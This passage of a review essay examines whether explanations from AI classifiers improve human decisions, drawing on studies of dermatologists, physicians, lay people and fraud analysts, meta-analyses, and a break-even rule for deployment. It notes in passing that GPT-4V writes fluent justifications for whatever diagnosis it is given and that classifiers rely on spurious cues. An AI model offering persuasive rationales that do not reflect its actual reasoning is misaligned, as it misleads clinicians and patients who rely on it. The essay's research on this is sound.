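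The work of Colin and colleagues would predict this. Their heat maps helped when the location of a feature revealed the classifier's rule, as it did when a classifier identified wolves by the snow around them. In a close-up of a mole, the classifier will usually rely on the mole itself, and a map that highlights the mole can't show whether its colour, border or asymmetry mattered. The maps in the lay study were probably also coarse, because the classifier divides a picture into squares 32 pixels wide, which gives a grid of only 7 by 7 at the usual input size. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of the field, also warns that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures in the lesion.

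A heat map that has no effect is safer than a text that misleads, but a developer has no reason to add it. Xu and colleagues suggest showing similar photographs to the public because they encourage active comparison, but people who saw them lost 17.0 points when the AI was wrong, slightly more than those who saw heat maps or only the prediction.

### The physicians gained most from the prediction alone

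Without help, the physicians named the right disease first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. These rates are low because the physicians had only a photograph, without an examination or medical history. With the AI, the rates rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The table gives the gains for each display, followed by the estimated effect of each explanation on the first diagnosis compared with seeing only the prediction.

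| What physicians saw | Gain, first diagnosis | Gain, any of three | Effect of explanation, AI right | Effect of explanation, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 | +45.0 | – | – |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 | −4.8 | +3.9 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 | −10.0 | +2.8 |

Zewe's MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction. That is true of the averages for the first diagnosis, but the 8.1-point difference between text and prediction alone could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4. None of the effects in the last two columns is significant either.

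Only physicians who began unaided can show how much the AI changed their accuracy, and with participants split across eight combinations of display and order, there were about 19 such physicians per display. That is too few to establish that text harms physicians or that heat maps are harmless to them. When the AI was right and dermatologists had rated the explanation highly, physicians gained about 60 points more with heat maps than with text. A difference that large, which hardly shows in the overall results, probably comes from very few cases.

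The researchers recruited physicians with an average of six years of experience through hospitals and several online platforms for medical professionals. But the preprint's statistical tables include a category of physicians aged under 18, so it seems at least one participant gave a false age or was not a physician.

Physicians who saw text explanations were, however, better at judging the reliability of their own diagnoses. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 for physicians without AI (p = 0.018). This could matter as much as a few points of accuracy, because a doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order a test or refer the patient to a specialist. When the AI was wrong, text explanations made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

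### Did the physicians really resist the AI's errors?

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong predictions, because their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. Their figures can't establish this, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time and so could lose at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay group could lose almost 70. If a physician first diagnoses a case of Lyme disease as psoriasis, then switches to pityriasis rosea because the AI suggests it, the physician has adopted the AI's error, but the score for the case is zero before and after. To measure overreliance in this task, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

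The same problem affects another of their measures. They call participants "deferential" if all their correct answers were on cases that the AI also got right. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 78% chance of getting two given cases wrong (0.885 × 0.885). Most physicians who ignored the AI would therefore have counted as deferential. For a lay person who is right 70% of the time, the chance is only 9%.

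This weakens the comparison with 320 medical students, which Xu and colleagues added because lay people and physicians had done different tasks. After adjustment for other factors, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). But people who know less dermatology are more likely to be wrong on their own about the cases the AI gets wrong, and so to meet the definition of deferential. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that deferential participants had lower accuracy before they saw the AI.

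Some evidence suggests that the physicians held on to their own opinions. With the AI's help, they put the right disease first in about 33% of cases and among their three diagnoses in about 60%, although the AI was right in about 79%. Many seem to have kept their own first choice and added the AI's suggestion below it. This is a sensible way to treat advice from an unfamiliar program, but here it lost them many correct answers. Such caution helps only when the AI is wrong, so a study has to measure how doctors respond to both right and wrong advice to tell whether they are being discerning or stubborn.

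Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians, too, may adopt wrong AI predictions, especially in difficult cases. They cite a study by Groh and colleagues in which the gap between primary care physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin shrank when they used an AI system that was 84% accurate, but grew when they used one that was 47% accurate.

### Whether to show the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when text came first, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not significant either. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu nevertheless says that text shown first produced particularly strong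 deference among physicians. By the end of the second round, the order had no measurable effect on accuracy in either group.

The recommendation may still be good, since following it takes a doctor only a little time. It would also give a hospital a record of each doctor's unaided opinion. The hospital could use that record to count how often doctors abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's output and how often they correct a wrong one, and could repeat the count with and without explanations.

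### Explanations made for dermatologists

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), a group led from the German Cancer Research Center, designed explanations specifically for dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, they trained a classifier on pictures in which dermatologists had marked the recognised signs of melanomas and moles. The classifier names the signs it detects and outlines where they are, so it needs no post-hoc explanation method.

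In the 2024 study, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it showed explanations. Their accuracy was slightly higher than with the AI's answer alone, but not significantly. Greater trust without a clear improvement in accuracy is worrying because doctors who trust a system more may check it less, but it doesn't prove overreliance, since doctors can also start out with too little trust in a good system.

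*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) did find a gain. In this second study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures, half of them melanomas, with the AI's answer. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same pictures again, now with explanations as well. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a little less than half a picture per dermatologist. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

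The study rightly compares explanations with the AI's answer alone, but the explanations always came second, so practice could account for some of the gain. The researchers point out that doctors remember medical images poorly, so participants are unlikely to have remembered particular moles. They could still have become more used to the display or paid more attention the second time. Showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have controlled for this. The gain was also clearer among the 51 who took part online (3.2 points, p = 0.018) than among the 25 tested in person with better eye-tracking equipment (2.3 points, p = 0.31), although a group that small was unlikely to produce a significant result.

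In the cases analysed for eye movements, dermatologists disagreed with the classifier 109 times out of 753 without explanations and 95 times with them. The explanations seem to have persuaded them to accept some right answers that they would otherwise have rejected. If the explanations had mainly helped them catch the classifier's mistakes, they should have disagreed more often. Where the classifier was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

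Several changes may explain why the 2025 study found a significant gain and the 2024 study did not. The newer classifier was more accurate (86.5% against 81%), and it showed only the sign it was most confident about instead of every sign it detected. Participants also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after every picture. A single well-supported sign is easier to check than a long list, so the simpler display may have been important.

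The newer system is less transparent than it looks. To train it on more pictures, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs. Both outputs draw on the same internal values, so they are probably related, but the displayed sign may not have determined the diagnosis. A dermatologist who confirms the sign therefore learns more about the mole than about how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

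### Radiologists, and a biased model

A study of 101 radiologists in *npj Digital Medicine* (2026) also found a benefit, this time from an AI model's step-by-step reasoning. This result and the 2025 melanoma study are the best evidence that explanations can improve specialists' decisions. The explanations in both studies were statements about the image, which a specialist can check against the image. Based on Fok's account of useful explanations, we would expect a benefit here, because looking for a named sign takes less effort than making the diagnosis from scratch.

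Heat maps did worse in a different kind of test, in which Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) gave clinicians predictions from a biased model. The heat maps did not protect the clinicians from the model's errors. A biased model is a good test of explanations because its mistakes have a common cause, which a heat map might be expected to reveal. But a clinician treating one patient sees only one map and can't look for a pattern across many.

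These studies therefore contradict one another less than their headlines do. The gains came from showing specialists explanations in the terms of their specialty. The failures involved heat maps, or text shown to people who couldn't judge it. Primary care physicians fall in between, because they could understand GPT-4V's medical terms but usually didn't know the diagnosis. The results for them are too imprecise to show whether the explanations helped.

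### The argument against explaining single diagnoses

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations are suitable for auditing a model but not for decisions about single patients. They recommended that doctors rely instead on thorough testing of the model, including tests on data from outside the hospital or collection where it was developed. Schoenegger and colleagues later gave similar advice for text detectors, but Ghassemi and colleagues apply theirs to trained professionals as well.

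In their 2024 paper, Chanda and colleagues call the main reason for this view the "interpretability gap". Suppose a classifier labels a mole as melanoma and a heat map highlights the mole's lower left. The dermatologist finds an irregular patch of pigment there and assumes that it influenced the classifier. But the map shows only which area influenced the classifier, not which feature in that area. The same area might contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which a classifier can learn to associate with melanoma. The dermatologist assumes a medical reason because that is the kind dermatologists know how to find. This is confirmation bias, and more medical knowledge can make it worse by supplying more reasons.

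An auditor can remove the ruler from the image and run the classifier again to test whether the ruler affects the result, as with the text in the horse photographs. A doctor rarely has the time or software to do this during an appointment.

Chanda and colleagues agree that testing is essential, but reply that doctors also need to understand a system's reasons before they can justifiably trust it, since they are responsible for the diagnosis. They propose replacing the heat map with an explanation that names the sign as well as its location. Such explanations were rare when they wrote. They cite a 2022 review of skin-cancer research that found 29 studies of explanations for dermoscopic images (close-ups taken through a special magnifier), 27 of which used post-hoc methods. The gain in their later study gives their reply some support, but doesn't refute Ghassemi and colleagues, who criticized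 the methods in use at the time. The results from dermatology so far fit Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts about heat maps.

If a classifier is right for 85 patients in 100, a doctor can't tell from its test results whether it is wrong about the patient in the room. A confidence score can help if it is accurate. An explanation would also help if it tended to look worse when the classifier was wrong. But in the study by Xu and colleagues, dermatologists rated some explanations of wrong diagnoses as good and some explanations of right diagnoses as poor.

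Ghassemi is also one of the senior researchers on the *Nature Medicine* study, so the study is not fully independent support for the 2021 argument. It also supports that argument only partly. Heat maps had no measurable benefit for either group, as expected from the argument, but GPT-4V's text helped physicians judge when they were right, which is a benefit in decisions about individual patients.

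### Can medical knowledge replace training in explanation methods?

According to Columbia DBMI, Xu thinks physicians and lay people responded differently because an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced person the explanation becomes part of the evidence. This is plausible for dermatologists looking at a mole, but less so for physicians who could name the disease in only 11.5% of cases, because most of them had no correct diagnosis to compare the explanation with. They may have known enough to rule out an absurd suggestion, but the study didn't record how anyone used the explanations.

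Medical knowledge and training in explanation methods also protect against different mistakes. Most doctors have only the first, which makes them untrained users. They can tell whether a border is irregular and how strongly that suggests melanoma, but they may not know that a heat map shows location and not cause, or that a language model was given the answer before it wrote the reasons. Such a doctor could confirm every sign in GPT-4V's text and mistake the agreement for a second opinion, when GPT-4V would have written equally fluent reasons for the opposite diagnosis if it had been given that one.

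Knowing the methods isn't enough either. The machine-learning researchers tested by Nguyen and colleagues did no better with Grad-CAM than lay people had, and most of the data scientists tested by Kaur and colleagues missed faults visible in their charts. The lay people in the skin study had read a page of instructions about the explanations and still followed wrong answers. That is very little training, though, and none of these studies compared trained and untrained people with the same medical knowledge.

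Among clinicians, experience doesn't consistently predict how much explanations help. In the 2024 melanoma study, dermatologists who used dermoscopy more gained more from explanations. The 2025 study measured experience in years and found no such relationship. In the skin-disease study, physicians and students who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking deferred less to the AI (p < 0.001). The test consists of non-medical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. This result is uncertain because the study's definition of deference is flawed, but a habit of checking easy answers may matter as much as knowledge of skin disease.

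An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would give half of a group of physicians an hour of training on how the explanations are made and where they mislead, including examples of convincing explanations for wrong diagnoses. All the physicians would then diagnose the same cases, with and without explanations, and the researchers would count how often each physician adopted a wrong answer from the AI or rejected a right one. Physicians should get the cases right at least half the time unaided, so that wrong predictions have room to lower their accuracy.

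## Two studies of fraud analysts that reached different conclusions

Fraud review is easier to reproduce in an experiment than skin diagnosis, where the doctors studied had to judge photographs without examining a patient. Fraud analysts already work at a screen, and the retailer eventually learns which purchases were fraudulent. Two studies tested whether explanations improved the decisions of the same three professional analysts. They reached different conclusions, which shows how much the result depends on the study's design.

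Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, runs a random forest that scores each purchase at a large online retailer from 0 to 1,000. The software approves purchases that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the ones in between, plus a few that the retailer's own rules pick out, so they mostly see purchases that the model can't classify with confidence. They can look at the addresses, items, buyer's device and card's history.

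Both studies used LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. TreeInterpreter follows a purchase down each tree and credits each feature with the change in risk at the branches that use it. If a branch on the shipping address raises the risk from 12% to 20%, the address gets 8 points. The analysts saw the six highest-scoring features, shown in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

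### The 2021 study

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts approve or decline 1,300 purchases, about half of them fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 purchases with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score added, then 300 with each kind of explanation.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Seconds per decision |
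|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Also LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Also SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made analysts faster but less accurate, barely better than a coin toss. Adding explanations seemed to recover at least half of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues also reported that explanations made decisions significantly faster, but this is true only compared with the data alone. The score by itself had already produced most or all of the time saving.

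The researchers warned against choosing popular explanation methods blindly, because analysts with explanations were still less accurate than analysts who saw nothing from the model. The analysts liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations varied little, with one feature appearing in 89.7% of them.

### What the follow-up changed

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. Four researchers from the 2021 study took part, and a shorter version of the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024.

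| Feature of the design | 2021 study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in the sample | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy | Money lost through errors |
| Cost of errors | All equal | Depends on the value and the type of error |
| Analyst's choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Baseline for explanations | Mainly data only | Data and score |
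| Placebo explanations | None | Random features, irrelevant features |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions about confidence | None | After every decision |

The share of fraud matters because it changes how often approving a purchase is correct. Someone who approved every purchase would be right about half the time in the 2021 sample and 85% of the time in the follow-up, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. Analysts who are used to mostly legitimate purchases may also approve too many when half are fraudulent.

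Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the cost of errors as "percent dollar regret", the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. They estimated that a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one, so approving a legitimate purchase of value v earns 4v. Missing a fraud costs 3v. Blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8v, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business (0.5 + 0.1 × 3).

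Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn the retailer $34,000. An analyst who misses 8 frauds and blocks 10 legitimate purchases makes 18 errors and costs the retailer $3,200, or 9.4% of that. An analyst who misses 10 frauds and blocks 5 legitimate purchases is more accurate, with 15 errors, but costs the retailer more, at $3,400, or 10.0%.

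The option to refer a purchase to a colleague also matters. An analyst who must approve or decline every purchase may rely on an explanation in a doubtful case they would normally refer. The follow-up counted referred purchases as correctly decided but added ten minutes to the decision time for each.

The placebo explanations served the same purpose as the random bar charts in the Airbnb experiment. They listed either features picked at random or useless ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

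### What the follow-up found

| What analysts saw | Money lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| Also SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
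| Also random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| Also irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

No explanation significantly reduced losses or improved accuracy compared with the score alone, and the real explanations did no better than the placebos. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest losses. This could be due to chance, but it shows how a developer who looked only at accuracy could choose the most expensive option.

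SHAP slowed analysts by 16 seconds per decision (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03). Part of the slowdown comes from the ten-minute penalty. With SHAP, analysts passed on about five more purchases out of 500 than with the score alone. This accounts for 6 of the 16 seconds, although the difference in purchases passed on was not significant. The penalty also accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved.

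Analysts said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They were less confident with the placebos and rated the information much worse, so they could tell a sensible list from a senseless one, but this made no measurable difference to the quality of their decisions. LIME, the method they had liked least in 2021, gave them the most confidence but did not reduce losses.

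The order of the conditions may have affected these results. All three analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, beginning with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Their confidence could have risen with practice. Practice should also have made them faster, so it can't explain why they slowed down when explanations appeared. Reading something new could explain the slowdown, which might shrink over time.

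### Why the results differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" from that of the 2021 study, which they say found that explanations produced a statistically significant increase in accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues, who ran the 2021 study, reported that the increase over the score alone was not significant. So neither study established that explanations improve decisions. The studies disagree more clearly about the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by nearly 6 in the follow-up.

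The mix of purchases explains some of the difference. If the analysts in 2021 had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate purchases in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 81% with explanations. The finding that analysts are most accurate without the model therefore depends on a sample in which fraud is more than three times as common as in their real work.

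But this adjustment doesn't remove the apparent benefit of explanations over the score alone. Applying the follow-up's costs doesn't remove it either, if every purchase has the same value. The analysts would have lost 13.8% with the score and 11.5% to 12.4% with explanations. The benefit disappeared in the follow-up mainly because analysts did much better with only the score, catching 49.3% of frauds instead of 25.0%. Chance may explain some of that difference, since the 2021 figure comes from about 100 frauds. The follow-up's analysts had also practised with the score, reviewed a more familiar mix of cases, and could pass on hard ones. These conditions all changed together, so the follow-up can't show which one mattered.

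### What three analysts can and cannot show

For a retailer deciding whether to add explanations to this screen, the follow-up's null result is still the better guide, provided the study was precise enough to detect a worthwhile benefit. The follow-up used the real rate of fraud, the real choices and an estimate of real costs. A benefit in the 2021 setting might have disappeared once any of those changed.

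The follow-up's estimates are imprecise. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' losses of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. These imply that SHAP could have reduced losses by about 2.4 percentage points or raised them by about 3.4. A reduction of 2.4 points would matter to a retailer, since it would save roughly a quarter of the money lost. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and a few expensive purchases can change the total considerably. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other values for the costs and found no significant differences, but this doesn't make up for the small sample.

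The study also can't rule out harm. Analysts caught about 39% of frauds with real explanations, compared with 49% with the score alone. This difference could be due to chance. They caught 38.7% with random features, which suggests that the content of the explanations did not cause the difference.

Martin and colleagues tested the explanations without analysts. They trained a model to detect fraud from the transaction, the score and the explanation, and compared it with a model that wasn't given the explanation. They found no significant benefit either, which suggests that the analysts were not overlooking a strong signal in the explanations. However, each test used only 500 purchases, so it could have missed a modest signal.

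Three analysts are too few to show how others would respond, although they were all that were available for this work. They knew a great deal about fraud, but nobody had trained them to judge the explanations, and each handled them differently. One worked faster by ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another carefully checked each explanation against the data. The analysts asked to see how accurate explanations had been on earlier purchases and whether they matched the team's past decisions. A list of six features doesn't help an analyst judge when to rely on an explanation, but either of these additions would. The study was also too short to test whether the regular feedback analysts normally get on their mistakes would teach them to use explanations better.

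Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, conclude from this study and one other that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". Two studies can't support such a general claim, but the other study gives some support to their advice to build aids for particular tasks. In it, people did a simplified version of matching papers to suitable reviewers. General-purpose explanations made their choices worse, while a tool that highlighted similar passages in the two documents being compared improved them without explaining the model.

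### Later studies of professionals at work

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), Feedzai researchers reported a larger experiment on the same question. They collected 3,735 case reviews and compared giving analysts no explanation with giving them each of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they treat a missing feature. No version significantly improved the analysts' accuracy, but three significantly raised their confidence.

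This supports the follow-up's result, but only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and four of the five datasets concerned other subjects, such as credit and maternal health. The results for each version are also imprecise. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, their accuracy with the most promising version could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 87%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that the higher confidence could lead to overreliance, but they didn't report whether people accepted more of the model's wrong answers.

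Professionals in other fields also welcome explanations, but it isn't clear that explanations improve their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations didn't significantly change how much of the AI's advice people accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were judging. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) found that explanations improved HR managers' opinion of recruiting software, mainly among managers who already knew something about AI. The study didn't measure their hiring decisions.

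Crime analysts seem to have been more careful. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues watched six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency use software that ranks past offences by how likely it is that the same person committed them. Coloured cells show how much each of five features, such as distance and similarity of behaviour, contributed to the ranking. The analysts looked at all five features but often checked the predictions against a separate table of the offenders' behaviour. The analysts always had the explanations, so the study can't show whether the cells improved their judgement.

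Some experiments measure the benefit of a whole AI system, including its explanations. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tested 167 security analysts, but those who saw the AI's verdict on an email also saw its reasons, so the study did not isolate the effect of the reasons.

The strongest field evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of a risk score shown without explanations. It involved child-protection workers in Colorado and covered 4,681 children. For some families, the workers could see a score from 1 to 20 while deciding whether to investigate. They knew what information the model used, but not why a particular score was high or low. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among these children than in the control group, and a broader index of harm was also slightly lower (p = 0.046). The trial didn't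 test whether adding explanations would have increased or reduced this benefit.

The workers also had information that the model lacked, because it summarised a family's history but did not use the new allegation, which they had just heard read aloud. Fraud analysts had less to add. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model used much the same signals as the analysts did.

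## From user-study results to advice on deployment

A school, hospital or retailer deciding whether to show explanations will rarely find a study of its own classifier, staff and cases, so it has to reason from experiments on other people doing other tasks. Pooled results give a rough idea of what to expect, but the effect in a particular workplace also depends on how often the classifier is right and how much harm its errors do.

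### The average gain from adding an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories with an AI's help. Each result is a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary).

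| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI's answer and explanation, against the answer alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is about eight points and an effect of 0.09 is a little over one point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answer.

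Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers criteria such as whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The gain over the answer alone was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The 0.28 is imprecise because only four studies had a high risk, but the more careful studies make a large average benefit unlikely.

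Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), so they are no reason to choose one type over another.

Haag left out studies in which people predicted a model's output and studies in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, so the average doesn't include experiments like the Vienna study or the two studies of fraud analysts. The average is also a poor forecast for any single system. Five of the 68 comparisons between showing an explanation and showing only the AI's answer produced most of the variation in results, which suggests that explanations usually make almost no difference but occasionally make a large one, in either direction.

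Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked whether a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, the combinations did worse on average, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the experiments with explanations also differed from those without in their tasks and participants.

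Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. On birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

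Their newer analysis seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. AI systems that explained their answers were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But the baseline is people with no AI, and the researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. They say these results don't establish causes.

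### Whether people learn how their decisions turned out

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when an AI is reliable. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the design of the experiments in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and did not tell participants the right answers. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback.

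When participants saw explanations but got no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (interval 0.11 to 0.48). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, but that estimate is based on only 24 results and is uncertain (interval −0.18 to 0.48). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve joint performance only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. That conclusion is too strong, because none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that improved joint performance.

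The idea still matters for deployment because workplaces differ so much in whether users can find out the correct answer. A retailer can tell its analysts which purchases proved fraudulent, and a biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma, but a teacher who accuses a student of using ChatGPT may never learn whether the student did.

### A break-even rule

An explanation that makes people follow the AI more often helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. Let a be the probability that the AI is right. Compared with showing only its answer, suppose the explanation raises people's accuracy by g percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by l points when it is wrong. The net effect is

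a·g − (1 − a)·l

This is zero when a·g = (1 − a)·l, so the break-even point is a = l/(g + l). The explanation raises overall accuracy when a is above this value and lowers it when a is below.

For example, if g = 2 and l = 6.5, the break-even point is 6.5/8.5, or about 0.76. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions with these values.

| AI's accuracy | Extra correct decisions when the AI is right | Correct decisions lost when it is wrong | Net change |
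|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 26 | −14 |
| 70% | 14 | 19.5 | −5.5 |
| 80% | 16 | 13 | +3 |
| 90% | 18 | 6.5 | +11.5 |

Real results can come close to the break-even point. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), one group, which saw predicted outcomes with each recommendation, followed 83.8% of the right recommendations and overrode 29.1% of the wrong ones. The averages over all three groups in the experiment were 81.6% and 35.1%. Relative to those averages, g is 2.2 and l is 6.0, so the break-even point is 73%. The study's overall accuracy implies that the AI was right about two-thirds of the time, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

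The rule treats all errors as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the loss l is multiplied by k, and the break-even point becomes k·l/(g + k·l). With the illustrative figures, it rises from 76% to 91% if k is 3 and to 97% if k is 10. It falls to 62% if k is 0.5, meaning that rejecting a right answer does twice as much harm as accepting a wrong one. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend measures that include the expected harm from different errors, because in fields such as radiology a rare error can matter more than average accuracy.

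The value of a must be measured on the cases in which people will see the explanation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector flags 40 of those and 19 of the 950 human essays. It classifies about 97% of all the essays correctly, but only 68% of the ones it flags. If teachers see explanations only for flagged essays, a is 68%. With g = 2 and l = 6.5, the explanations would do harm, even though the detector's overall accuracy is far above the break-even point. The same applies to fraud analysts, who mainly see doubtful purchases.

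For the same reason, a developer shouldn't rely on the overall result of an experiment in which half of the AI's answers were wrong. It is better to take g and l from the experiment and a from the working system. This assumes that people respond to an explanation the same way however often the AI fails, but people who keep meeting errors may become more sceptical. An experiment with a realistic error rate avoids this problem but needs many more cases to measure l well.

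The break-even point is also only as precise as the estimates of g and l. If a study estimates g at 0 to 4 points and l at 2 to 11, the break-even point could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

Sometimes an explanation makes people more sceptical of every answer. Then g and l are both negative and the rule reverses, so the explanation helps only if the AI's accuracy is below the break-even point. The best explanations make people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, so they help whatever the AI's accuracy. Researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong answers to show which kind of explanation they tested.

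*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in plain language raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But it cautions that this is not evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If people simply followed the AI more, the benefit could disappear with a less accurate AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow the AI more, but largely when it was wrong. Overall accuracy didn't change, so measuring only accuracy can miss a rise in overreliance.

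### Harm, no detected benefit, and benefit for some users

When a study finds that an explanation harms users, it supports the firmest advice, which is not to show that explanation to similar users for the same task. The Vienna study found such harm from LIME. The result no longer applies if a developer changes the display, the users or the task, so the developer has to test again.

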